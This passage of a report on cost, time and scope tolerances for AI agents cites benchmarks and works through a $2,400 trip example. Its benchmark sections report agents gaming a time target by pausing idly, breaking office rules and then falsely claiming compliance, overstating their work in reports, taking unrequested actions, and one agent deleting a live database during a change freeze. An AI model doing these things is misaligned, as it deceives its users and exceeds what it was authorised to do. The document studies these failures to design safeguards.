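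The wider limit also misses more real faults. The table shows how often each tolerance would catch a fault that raises the average cost by 25% or 50%, assuming the spread stays the same.

| Tolerance | Normal runs that exceed it | Caught if a fault adds 25% | Caught if a fault adds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 73% | 95% |
| 25% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 41% | 5% | 26% | 64% |

With the 41% tolerance, about three quarters of the smaller faults go unreported. Real costs are probably harder to monitor, because they can rise much further above the average than they can fall below it. If costs have Smékal's spread and follow a lognormal distribution, which is skewed in this way, 37% of runs cost at least 10% more than the median run, and the tolerance would have to be 62% to reduce false alarms to 5%.

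These alarms are false only in that the agent is working normally. The user still pays the extra, so the question may be worth asking anyway under the p × L rule.

Setting one tolerance for a batch of jobs reduces the noise. If an agent does 25 similar jobs whose costs vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 5%, and a 10% tolerance produces a false alarm about 2% of the time. But as with the Ford-class carriers, the total can hide a large overrun, because one job that costs double adds only 4% to it.

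### Keeping track of what is left

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method for making agents aware of a budget. The agents answer hard questions using a web search tool and a tool that opens pages, each with its own limit on calls. After every call, a "Budget Tracker" adds a short note to the agent's context with the number of calls used and remaining. The agent also gets advice at the start on how to use the tools when its remaining budget is high or low.

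A fuller version, called BATS, uses the remaining budget to decide when to change course. The agent keeps a checklist of steps it has completed, tried or abandoned. It checks each possible answer against the requirements in the question and accepts the answer if it meets them all. If some requirements are still unverified but the search looks promising and the budget allows, the agent continues. If the answer contradicts a requirement, or too little budget remains to pursue it, the agent drops that line of search and tries another. Software ends the run when either tool's allowance runs out.

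The tracker alone raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of search questions. The next table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of these sets.

| Method | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls, the agent did as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no tracker, at 31% lower cost. But when the limit was 10 in both cases, the agent spent 31% more with the tracker than without it, because it used more of its allowance. Knowing the remaining budget seems to help an agent spend well, but not necessarily spend less. A user who allows an extra £20 in case prices rise may not want the agent to look for ways to spend it.

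Like an ordinary spending cap, the tracker leaves out the cost of the remaining work.

### Forecasts during a run

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models can estimate that remaining cost. They recorded five models working without a limit on puzzles, web searches, coding problems and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the model that produced it and asked it at every step either to estimate a range for the remaining cost or to warn that it could no longer finish within the budget.

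The models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it in all 20 combinations of model and task. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their predictions of success fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. The warnings were still useful, because stopping at the first one would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, although it would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

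Simple arithmetic often forecast the warehouse's spending as well as the models did. If the agent has spent $400 after four of 12 turns, multiplying the average spending per turn by 12 gives a total of $1,200. This works only if someone knows how many turns remain, which is rarely the case in a coding task.

A separate program can forecast costs better than the agents can if it has records to learn from. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model on past runs to update its forecast after each step. They compared its forecasts with the agents' own, both given as ranges that should contain the true cost 90% of the time.

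| When the forecast was made | Agent's own range contained the true cost | TokenCast's range did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 52.7% | 82.0% |
| During the task | 77.0% | 91.2% |

TokenCast's gain in accuracy came mostly from forecasts made during the run. Its forecasts before the task were slightly worse on average than those of the best alternative method. It also needs relevant examples. On new kinds of task, its errors during the run were 47% larger than those of the agent's own estimates, but they were 15% smaller once it had learned from 20 examples.

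An outside forecast is also useful for re-approval because it doesn't depend on an agent that may be biased towards continuing. But updating it after every step could cause more false alarms, since each new forecast might exceed the limit by chance.

### When the limit is only an instruction

Many tests give the agent a limit that it must keep to. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on filling a shopping basket. When the user set a maximum price, 85% of the results respected it, and 87% fell within the range when the user stated one. When the user asked to spend "around" a sum, only 49% fell within the intended range, often because the agent spent too little. An instruction to spend "at most £420" is therefore safer than one to spend "around £400".

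Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and the results depended heavily on the model. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. Fable usually ran over on the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest. But the requested time was a target, not a maximum, and some agents met it by waiting. Of 158 Astra runs with records clear enough to classify, 14 included a deliberate pause after the work appeared to be finished.

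The newest models do well with small purchases. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models real digital money to buy data from simulated sellers. The models passed 304 of 324 runs that mainly tested buying within a budget. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks each, though each failed one task for another reason. (The researchers' company runs the service through which the agents reached the models.)

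An agent could stay within budget and still waste money. In one task with a $0.024 limit, a seller asked for a second payment for a document that the agent had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again and failed the task, spending $0.013 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the document elsewhere and passed, spending $0.022. Both totals were under the limit, so a tolerance on total spending would not have caught the duplicate payment.

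Training can make agents keep to limits more reliably. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small models that had struggled to finish tasks within a budget, even with a running count of what remained. Penalising the models for exceeding the budget helped, and a fixed penalty generally produced the best compliance because it made failing within the budget score higher than succeeding over it. That ranking is right for a firm limit, but an agent working to a tolerance must also ask for more, which this training did not reward.

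Stating a limit on scope seems to help too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a test of whether agents take unrequested actions during harmless tasks. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), removing the sentence that stated the permitted scope raised Claude Code's rate of such actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

The agent also has to be able to see the limit throughout the task. On long tasks, software summarizes earlier messages to save space, and the summary may leave out the limit. In experiments reported in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never broke the constraints when the summary kept them, but did so 87% of the time when it left them out.

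### Limits that software enforces

The tests differ in what happens when an agent tries to go further.

| Test | Limit | What held the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Calls per tool | Software ended the run |
| *ComboShoppingBench* | Price of the basket | The agent |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Requested working time | The agent, with a hidden cutoff at twice the longest request for the task |
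| Lamb and colleagues | Tokens, tool calls or steps | Mostly the agent |

Software can also overshoot a limit. *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for hardware design, checks time, tokens and tool calls only between steps, so a single long step can exceed the limit before the next check. Enforcement may also be missing without anyone noticing. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports such a defect in its own software and suggests asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement. It also describes a July 2025 case in which an agent deleted a live database during a change freeze. The agent had acknowledged the freeze, but nothing in the system blocked the deletion.

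*Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed budget overruns in deployed agent software from 2023 to 2026. The list doesn't include runs that stayed within budget, so it can't show how common overruns are.

### Stopping and telling the user

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of what an agent does when it can't finish a task within its authority. It contains 97 office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. In one, a payment needed two signatures and had only one. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so the right response was to do part of the work, stop and report. The researchers tested twelve open models, with and without instructions and reminders to keep going until the task was done.

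| Where the rule appeared | Broke it without pressure to finish | Broke it with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98% of the cases where agents under pressure to finish broke a rule set out in a document, the relevant passage had appeared before the agent first used a work tool. A tolerance is therefore safer in the user's instruction than in a policy file. With document rules and pressure to finish, violation rates ranged from 1% for GLM 5.3 to 90% for gpt-oss-120b. The test included no proprietary models, and its rules concerned permissions, not amounts, so the rates may not carry over to a price limit.

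Lee and colleagues also examined the final reports after 178 violations. In 60, the agent falsely reported that it had complied. In 49, it described what it had done without calling it a violation, and in two it left the action out. Only 67 reports (38%) disclosed the violation. The sample contained only tasks on which the model had followed the rule when not under pressure, so 38% is not a general rate of honesty. Even so, a user can't rely on the agent's account alone. A payment record would show an unapproved booking even if the agent's report denied or omitted it.

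A false report of progress can also make the cost forecast wrong. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished will estimate the remaining cost at zero. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user that all the findings would now appear, but the screen still requested only 100.

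### What the benchmarks leave out

Most evaluations are not designed to show whether an agent would ask for re-approval before running out of budget. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 102 evaluations. Ninety did not specify whether the agent knew its budget, and 79 counted running out of budget as an ordinary failure. Fifty-eight did not record stopping safely or escalating as a separate outcome, so an agent that stopped to ask could score the same as one that gave a wrong answer.

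None of the tests above seems to have combined an approved figure, a tolerance and a user who could approve more spending. A test of re-approval would raise the price partway through a task and record whether the agent asked before spending, spent first and reported afterwards, or said nothing. Some increases should stay within the limit and others should exceed it. If the limit were £420, and half the conference trips rose to £418 and half to £440, an agent that always asked would be right half the time, as would one that never asked.

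## Writing tolerances for an agent

Several designers have published rules for when an agent should stop and ask, and most of the rules include a number. None compares a forecast with a plan the user approved, but someone writing tolerances for an agent could use something from each.

### Published rules for stopping

The simplest rule comes from a textbook. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, has an agent escalate if at least one of these is true:

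- the agent's estimated chance of success is below a threshold
- the action is irreversible
- the cost is above the amount that the agent may spend on its own

One condition is enough to require approval, so an agent that is certain it can delete a folder still has to ask first. Roitman doesn't suggest values for the thresholds or report a test of the rule. The chance that an action succeeds is also different from the chance that the user would agree to it. For example, an agent may be 99% sure that it can book a hotel the user would reject.

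In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action has a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent adds up the scores as it works. When the sum reaches the commander's limit, the agent pauses until a person authorizes it to continue. The agent must also show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use, so the commander can see the limit approaching.

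Adding up scores catches a series of small commitments that would each look harmless. But no single action can score more than 1, so an agent with a budget of 5 could make five nonrefundable bookings, perhaps a whole trip, before it had to pause. Sahoo ran no experiment but illustrates the idea with an invented mission in which eight drones each have a budget of 5 points and the group has a limit of 25.

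*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library of the same name that can give an agent a budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars. When the agent hands part of a task to another agent, it also hands over part of its budget. If it has $2,400 and gives $1,000 to a second agent that books hotels, it has $1,400 left. Without that subtraction, both agents could spend the same $1,000. Even this simple arithmetic needs testing, because an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have increased its own budget by handing over minus $500.

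Sikaroudi's experiment tested a rule that an airline's agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. Simulated customers withheld the yes the first time and told the agent to "just do it and stop asking". The experiment did not test these budgets.

| Model | What held the agent to the rule | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Instructions only | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
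| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Instructions only | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |

Concordat withheld the tools that change bookings until the customer's latest message contained a yes. It was certain to score zero violations, because the experiment used the same definition of a yes. The more useful result is how often the ordinary agent broke the rule when customers didn't cooperate. It followed the rule every time they did, so a tolerance that exists only as an instruction may look reliable until a user is in a hurry. The differences in the last column could be due to chance.

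*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator set two thresholds for the share of the budget spent. If these are 50% and 80%, an agent that has produced nothing usable by 50% must turn to producing a draft or a saved partial result. From 80%, it may do nothing else until it has one. At 100%, it stops. The agent never asks the user for more money, so this is not a re-approval rule, but it reduces the chance that the user pays for nothing.

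A stricter version lets the agent take a step only if the budget covers the money already spent, the step itself and the cost of producing something usable afterwards. This is close to the forecast total, S + R. A travel-booking agent following this rule would not buy a flight unless the remaining money could also pay for a hotel.

The researchers tested their full system on 612 recorded runs and compared it with a simpler one that checked only users' roles and a list of permitted tools. Of the 44 runs that exhausted their budget, 18 ended with nothing usable under the simpler system, compared with none under the new one. But the new system interfered with more harmless actions (4.2% versus 2.1%) and completed fewer tasks (86.9% versus 90.7%). The researchers built the test cases themselves and checked only that a result existed, not whether it was any good.

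### Signed limits in a payment standard

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two ways to buy. If the user is present for the purchase, they approve the exact basket and price. Otherwise, they sign an "open" mandate beforehand, a digital record of the conditions under which the agent may buy. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase, and the seller and the payment provider check it against the user's conditions.

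Version 0.2 lets the user limit:

- the amount of a payment, as a range
- the total over repeated payments
- the sellers and payment methods
- the items and their quantities
- the payment date

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not a language model, to make these checks. It also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. If a condition remains unresolved, the seller or payment provider can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly. The agent can't use the same open mandate for a second purchase until it receives a receipt rejecting the first.

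These rules limit the damage a dishonest or confused agent could do, but they include no approved plan against which to measure deviations. Each seller sees only its own sale, and the payment provider sees past payments but not the cost of what the agent has yet to buy. The check on items does not support dividing one mandate among several checkouts, so a trip with five sellers would probably need several mandates. Developers can add new kinds of condition to AP2, including a tolerance, but software with access to the whole plan would have to supply the forecast. The documentation reports no test of whether people set sensible limits with the protocol.

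### Why a cap is not enough

Suppose a user approves a $2,400 trip with five bookings, and the agent expects to finish in three hours. Some of the prices then change.

| Booking | Approved price | Latest price |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | $850 | $940 |
| Hotel | $1,000 | $1,190, including $80 in taxes |
| Conference ticket | $350 | $350 |
| Train | $120 | $120 |
| Airport transfer | $80 | $80 |
| Total | $2,400 | $2,680 |

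If the agent's only limit were $500 per payment, it would ask for approval again for the flight and the hotel, even at the prices the user had just approved. It would not ask if the three cheaper bookings rose by a total of $260, almost 11% of the trip's price.

A cap of $2,640 on total spending is better, but it takes effect late. If the agent pays in the order of the table, it has spent $2,600 after four bookings, and the cap prevents it from buying the $80 airport transfer. By then the user can do little except pay another $40 or find their own way from the airport. An agent that compares the forecast total with the same $2,640 stops after buying the flight, when the user still has $1,740 to spend and a choice of hotels.

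The cap is still a good backup, and the user could sign a hard limit a little above the point where the agent should ask.

### A trip approved at $2,400

Let the tolerance be 10% over the current baseline and 20% over the original, for the reason that led Congress to measure weapons programs against two baselines. If F is the forecast total, the agent must ask before its next payment when

F > 1.10 × current baseline, or F > 1.20 × original baseline.

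At the start both baselines are $2,400, so the limits are $2,640 and $2,880.

| What happens | Forecast | Compared with current baseline | Compared with original baseline | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves the plan | $2,400 | 0% | 0% | Starts |
| Flight costs $90 more | $2,490 | +3.8% | +3.8% | Buys it |
| Hotel costs $110 more | $2,600 | +8.3% | +8.3% | Continues |
| Agent adds $80 in hotel taxes | $2,680 | +11.7% | +11.7% | Asks before paying for the hotel |
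| User approves $2,700 as the new plan | $2,680 | −0.7% | +11.7% | Buys the hotel room |
| Conference ticket costs $250 more | $2,930 | +8.5% | +22.1% | Asks before buying the ticket |

If the agent left out the taxes, it would reach the hotel's payment page with a forecast of $2,600 and no reason to stop.

When the user approves $2,700, the limit of 10% over the current baseline rises to $2,970. The limit over the original baseline stays at $2,880, so the user has in effect allowed another $180. Without the second limit, the trip's price could have risen almost 24% above the first approved price with the agent asking the user only once.

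If the user also accepts $2,930, the trip will stay above both of its original limits, and the agent would have to ask about every further increase. The user should then set a new upper limit, such as $3,000. The agent's messages should still show the original $2,400.

The 10% tolerance is a choice, and the p × L rule shows which users it suits. With the refusal rates from the earlier $400 example, the gain from asking about a 10% overrun on $2,400 is $12, so the tolerance suits a user who loses about $12 by being interrupted, perhaps in a meeting. For a user who loses $3, the agent should ask when the overrun reaches about 5.5%, or $130. These figures apply to prices the agent can look up. The agent's own computing costs vary much more, so a 10% tolerance on them would cause frequent false alarms.

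### Adding time and scope

The user approved the plan at 1 p.m. and expects the bookings by 4 p.m. A time tolerance of one hour means the agent must ask the user if it expects to finish after 5 p.m. Agents often misjudge how long their work will take, so a deadline that matters to the user, such as the end of the working day, is a better basis for the tolerance than a percentage of the agent's estimate.

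The designer also has to decide whether time spent waiting for the user counts toward the time limit. If it doesn't, an agent could wait until midnight and still be on time. If it does, the agent can work out when it needs an answer and include that time in its message. For example, an agent that asks about the hotel at 2:20 p.m. and has 70 minutes of work left must resume by 3:50 p.m. to finish by 5.

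Scope is harder to measure because someone must choose what to count. For the trip, the agent could compare its current list of bookings with the approved list and count every addition, removal and replacement. A tolerance of zero would be reasonable, since there are only five bookings. A coding agent might need a higher tolerance. If the plan names four files, the user could let the agent change two others and require it to ask before changing a seventh.

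A user can also approve substitutes in advance. In an example from AP2, the user wants one pair of shoes, in either of two styles, and a pair of socks. A basket passes only if it contains the socks and just one of the two styles. The travel plan could similarly name two acceptable hotels and let the agent switch between them without asking.

A tolerance based on counts can flag harmless changes and miss serious ones. If an airline sells the flight and hotel as a package, the number of bookings falls from five to four although the user gets the same trip. If the agent makes all five bookings in the wrong city, the number doesn't change. The plan should therefore also record the details that made it acceptable, such as the city, dates, traveler's name and latest arrival time, and the agent should ask before changing any of them.

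### Acts that need consent at any price

The conference ticket rose from $350 to $600 because the user's membership of a professional society had lapsed, which ended a discount. The agent finds that renewing the membership would cost $120 and restore the old ticket price. The forecast would then be $2,800, below both cost limits. An agent that followed only those limits could renew the membership without asking, even if the society would charge the user again every year.

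Some acts, such as buying a nonrefundable fare, should therefore need consent whatever they cost or save. Suppose the agent is about to buy the refundable ticket for $940 when it finds a nonrefundable one for $790. Switching lowers the forecast by $150, so no limit on overspending would stop it. If q is the chance that the user cancels, and a refundable ticket returns the full price, the expected cost of the refundable ticket is (1 − q) × $940. The nonrefundable ticket always costs $790, so it is the better choice only if q is below 16%. The user may know of a reason the trip could be cancelled that the agent probably doesn't, such as a relative's illness or a manager who has not yet confirmed the trip.

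Paying a new payee also needs the user's consent, whatever the price, as it does under EU payment law. A website that imitates a hotel might offer the $1,190 room for $1,100. An agent with a cost tolerance would treat this as a $90 saving, but the user could lose $1,100 and have no room. The user can avoid some requests for consent by approving several sellers in advance, as AP2 allows.

The forecast doesn't include a price for personal data. A hotel might ask for a scan of the user's passport, or an insurer for their medical history. The user can cancel a room but can't take back information a company has already read. A user who lets an airline have their passport number hasn't agreed to let a discount site have it, so the plan should record both the information and who may receive it.

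*Think Before You Act* goes further. *Think Before You Act* (2026) requires a person to confirm every irreversible action, even one that seems to comply with all the rules. Taken literally, this would mean a second question about a nonrefundable conference ticket that the user has already approved. It makes more sense to ask only about irreversible acts that the approved plan did not show. For this trip, the list could be:

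- accepting stricter cancellation terms than those in the plan
- paying a seller that the user has not approved
- giving personal data to a new recipient, or giving more of it
- starting a subscription or other repeated charge
- changing any of the limits

The last item matters because an agent that could widen its own tolerance would not have one.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much harm they could do. Broad categories of action block safe actions, and very fine ones take a lot of work to maintain. For example, "sharing data" would cover typing the user's name into every booking form, so the list should name the information that matters.

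Software should enforce the list where it can. Concordat's method of withholding tools would work for payments to new sellers. It would work less well for cancellation terms, because something has to read the terms before software can detect a change.

### The message to the user

When the forecast reaches $2,680, the agent could send this exception report:

> Your trip will probably cost $2,680. You approved $2,400 and asked me to check with you above $2,640.
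>
> I have bought the flight, which cost $90 more than planned. The hotel now costs $110 more, plus $80 in taxes that I had left out. The dates, sellers and cancellation terms have not changed.
>
> You could:
>
> - keep this hotel, for a total of $2,680
> - take a hotel 20 minutes farther from the conference, for a total of $2,530
> - stop here and cancel the flight, with no cancellation fee until midnight
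>
> I would keep this hotel because your first session starts at 8 a.m. The hotel is holding the room until 3:30 p.m. If I don't hear from you by then, I will let the room go and buy nothing else.

The report has the parts that PRINCE2 requires, in about 140 words. *Think Before You Act* suggests a shorter message with the intended action, the rule that stopped it, and the agent's reasoning about whether the action is allowed. The user would learn why the agent had stopped, but not that a cheaper hotel was available.

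The user's answer can also be ambiguous. "$2,700 is fine" may mean that $2,700 is the new plan, so the agent can go up to $2,880 under the usual tolerance before asking again, or that $2,700 is the most the user will pay. PRINCE2 boards have a similar choice between approving a new plan and adjusting the tolerance. Many users would probably mean $2,700 as a limit, so the agent should treat an unclear answer that way.

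Two buttons, labelled "Make $2,700 the new plan and ask me again above $2,880" and "Spend no more than $2,700", would remove the doubt. Buttons also avoid a weakness Sikaroudi points out in the Concordat experiment, where the software would have accepted "yes, but not that one" as a yes.

### What the agent may do while it waits

The safest design is to suspend all of the agent's work when it escalates until the approver responds, as in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). This is easy to enforce, but if the approver takes an hour to respond, the agent loses an hour of work and can't notice if a cheaper room becomes available in the meantime.

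Under Sahoo's less drastic rule, an agent that has missed a scheduled check-in with its operator may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. The travel agent could follow the same rule while it waits. It could compare hotels, update the forecast, fill in forms without submitting them, and extend a free hold on the room if the user has allowed holds. It could not pay for the hotel or send anyone the user's passport details. It also should not cancel the flight, even though cancelling is free, because buying the same seat again may cost more.

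The right action is less clear for bookings that have not changed. The train still costs $120, and the user has approved it. If the ticket is fully refundable, the agent can buy it now, because cancelling would cost nothing if the user decides not to travel. If it isn't, the agent should wait, because the user approved the train as part of a trip that may no longer happen.

Waiting for the user's answer can cost money. If the train fare rises at 3 p.m., the agent should say so in its message and offer to buy the ticket at once. If the message mentions only the hotel, the user may reasonably put off answering and then have to pay more for the train.

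The agent should check the prices again when the user answers. Suppose the user chooses the first hotel at 3:15 p.m. and sets $2,700 as the most they will pay. If the room has risen by $10, the total is $2,690 and the agent can go ahead. If it has risen by $100, the agent must ask again, even though the user has just approved that hotel. An approval should also expire, because prices may change between Tuesday afternoon and Friday. AP2 recommends short-lived mandates for the same reason.

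If the user doesn't answer, the agent should buy nothing more, save its work and explain how to resume. Roitman likewise recommends that an agent that can't finish a task report what it has done, why it stopped and what would let it continue. One reminder before the flight's refund period ends would be sensible, but repeated reminders might lead the user to click "yes" just to make them stop.

### What the numbers miss

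A trip can stay within every limit and still be one the user would have refused. Suppose the agent replaces the afternoon flight with one that lands at 11 p.m. The airline, cost, number of bookings and cancellation terms stay the same, but the user misses dinner with an old friend, which was half the reason for going. The plan could have included a latest arrival time, but only if the user had thought to mention the dinner.

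Limits could make this problem worse, since the agent can meet them by saving money on things nobody measures, such as a quiet room. Good records don't solve this. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes AP2 in its headline as "no help when it buys something you didn't approve". A signed mandate can show that the user allowed a hotel at up to $1,200, but not that they would have wanted the one the agent chose.

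Models' judgment about consent is not yet reliable enough for an agent to decide which changes matter without numeric tolerances. A capable model might well notice that 11 p.m. is an odd time to arrive before an 8 a.m. session. But Anthropic's reviewing model missed 17% of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the customers in Sikaroudi's experiment often persuaded the agent to break even the plain rule of getting a yes. The agent may also have an interest in continuing, like a mortgage lender deciding which changes are "material".

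It is better to combine numerical limits, a list of acts and the agent's judgment, but to let the agent use its judgment only to add questions. The limits and the list determine when the agent must ask. The agent may also ask about anything else it thinks would matter to the user, but it may not skip a required question because it expects a yes.

| Change to the trip | Cost limit | List of acts | Agent's judgment |
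|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small fees of $25 each | Agent asks, at 10.4% | No question | Might ask |
| Nonrefundable fare that saves $150 | No question | Agent asks | Might ask |
| $120 membership that renews every year | No question | Agent asks | Might ask |
| Same price, but arrival at 11 p.m. | No question | No question | Might ask |

The fees show why the list can't replace the numerical limits. No single fee is large enough to justify asking the user, and none involves a new kind of act, but together they total $250. The last row supports the objection, since only the agent's judgment can keep the user from missing dinner.

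Some evidence suggests that combining rules catches more violations. Tripathi and colleagues tested a system that checked budgets, data, approvals and several other conditions together. It stopped or restricted 94.8% of the actions that broke a policy, compared with 67.1% for the simpler system. The largest gains came where the user and the tool each had permission but the action broke some other condition, much as a cheap fare can meet the budget and still be wrong. But the study tested company security rules on the researchers' own test cases. Nobody seems to have tested whether users are happier with trips planned under a combined rule.

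Each added rule also makes the agent ask the user more questions. The easiest to limit are those the agent asks only on its own judgment, for example to two per trip. The agent can list its remaining doubts in a summary of the finished itinerary, sent while the bookings are still refundable. The user in the example would then have until midnight to notice the 11 p.m. arrival and change the flight.
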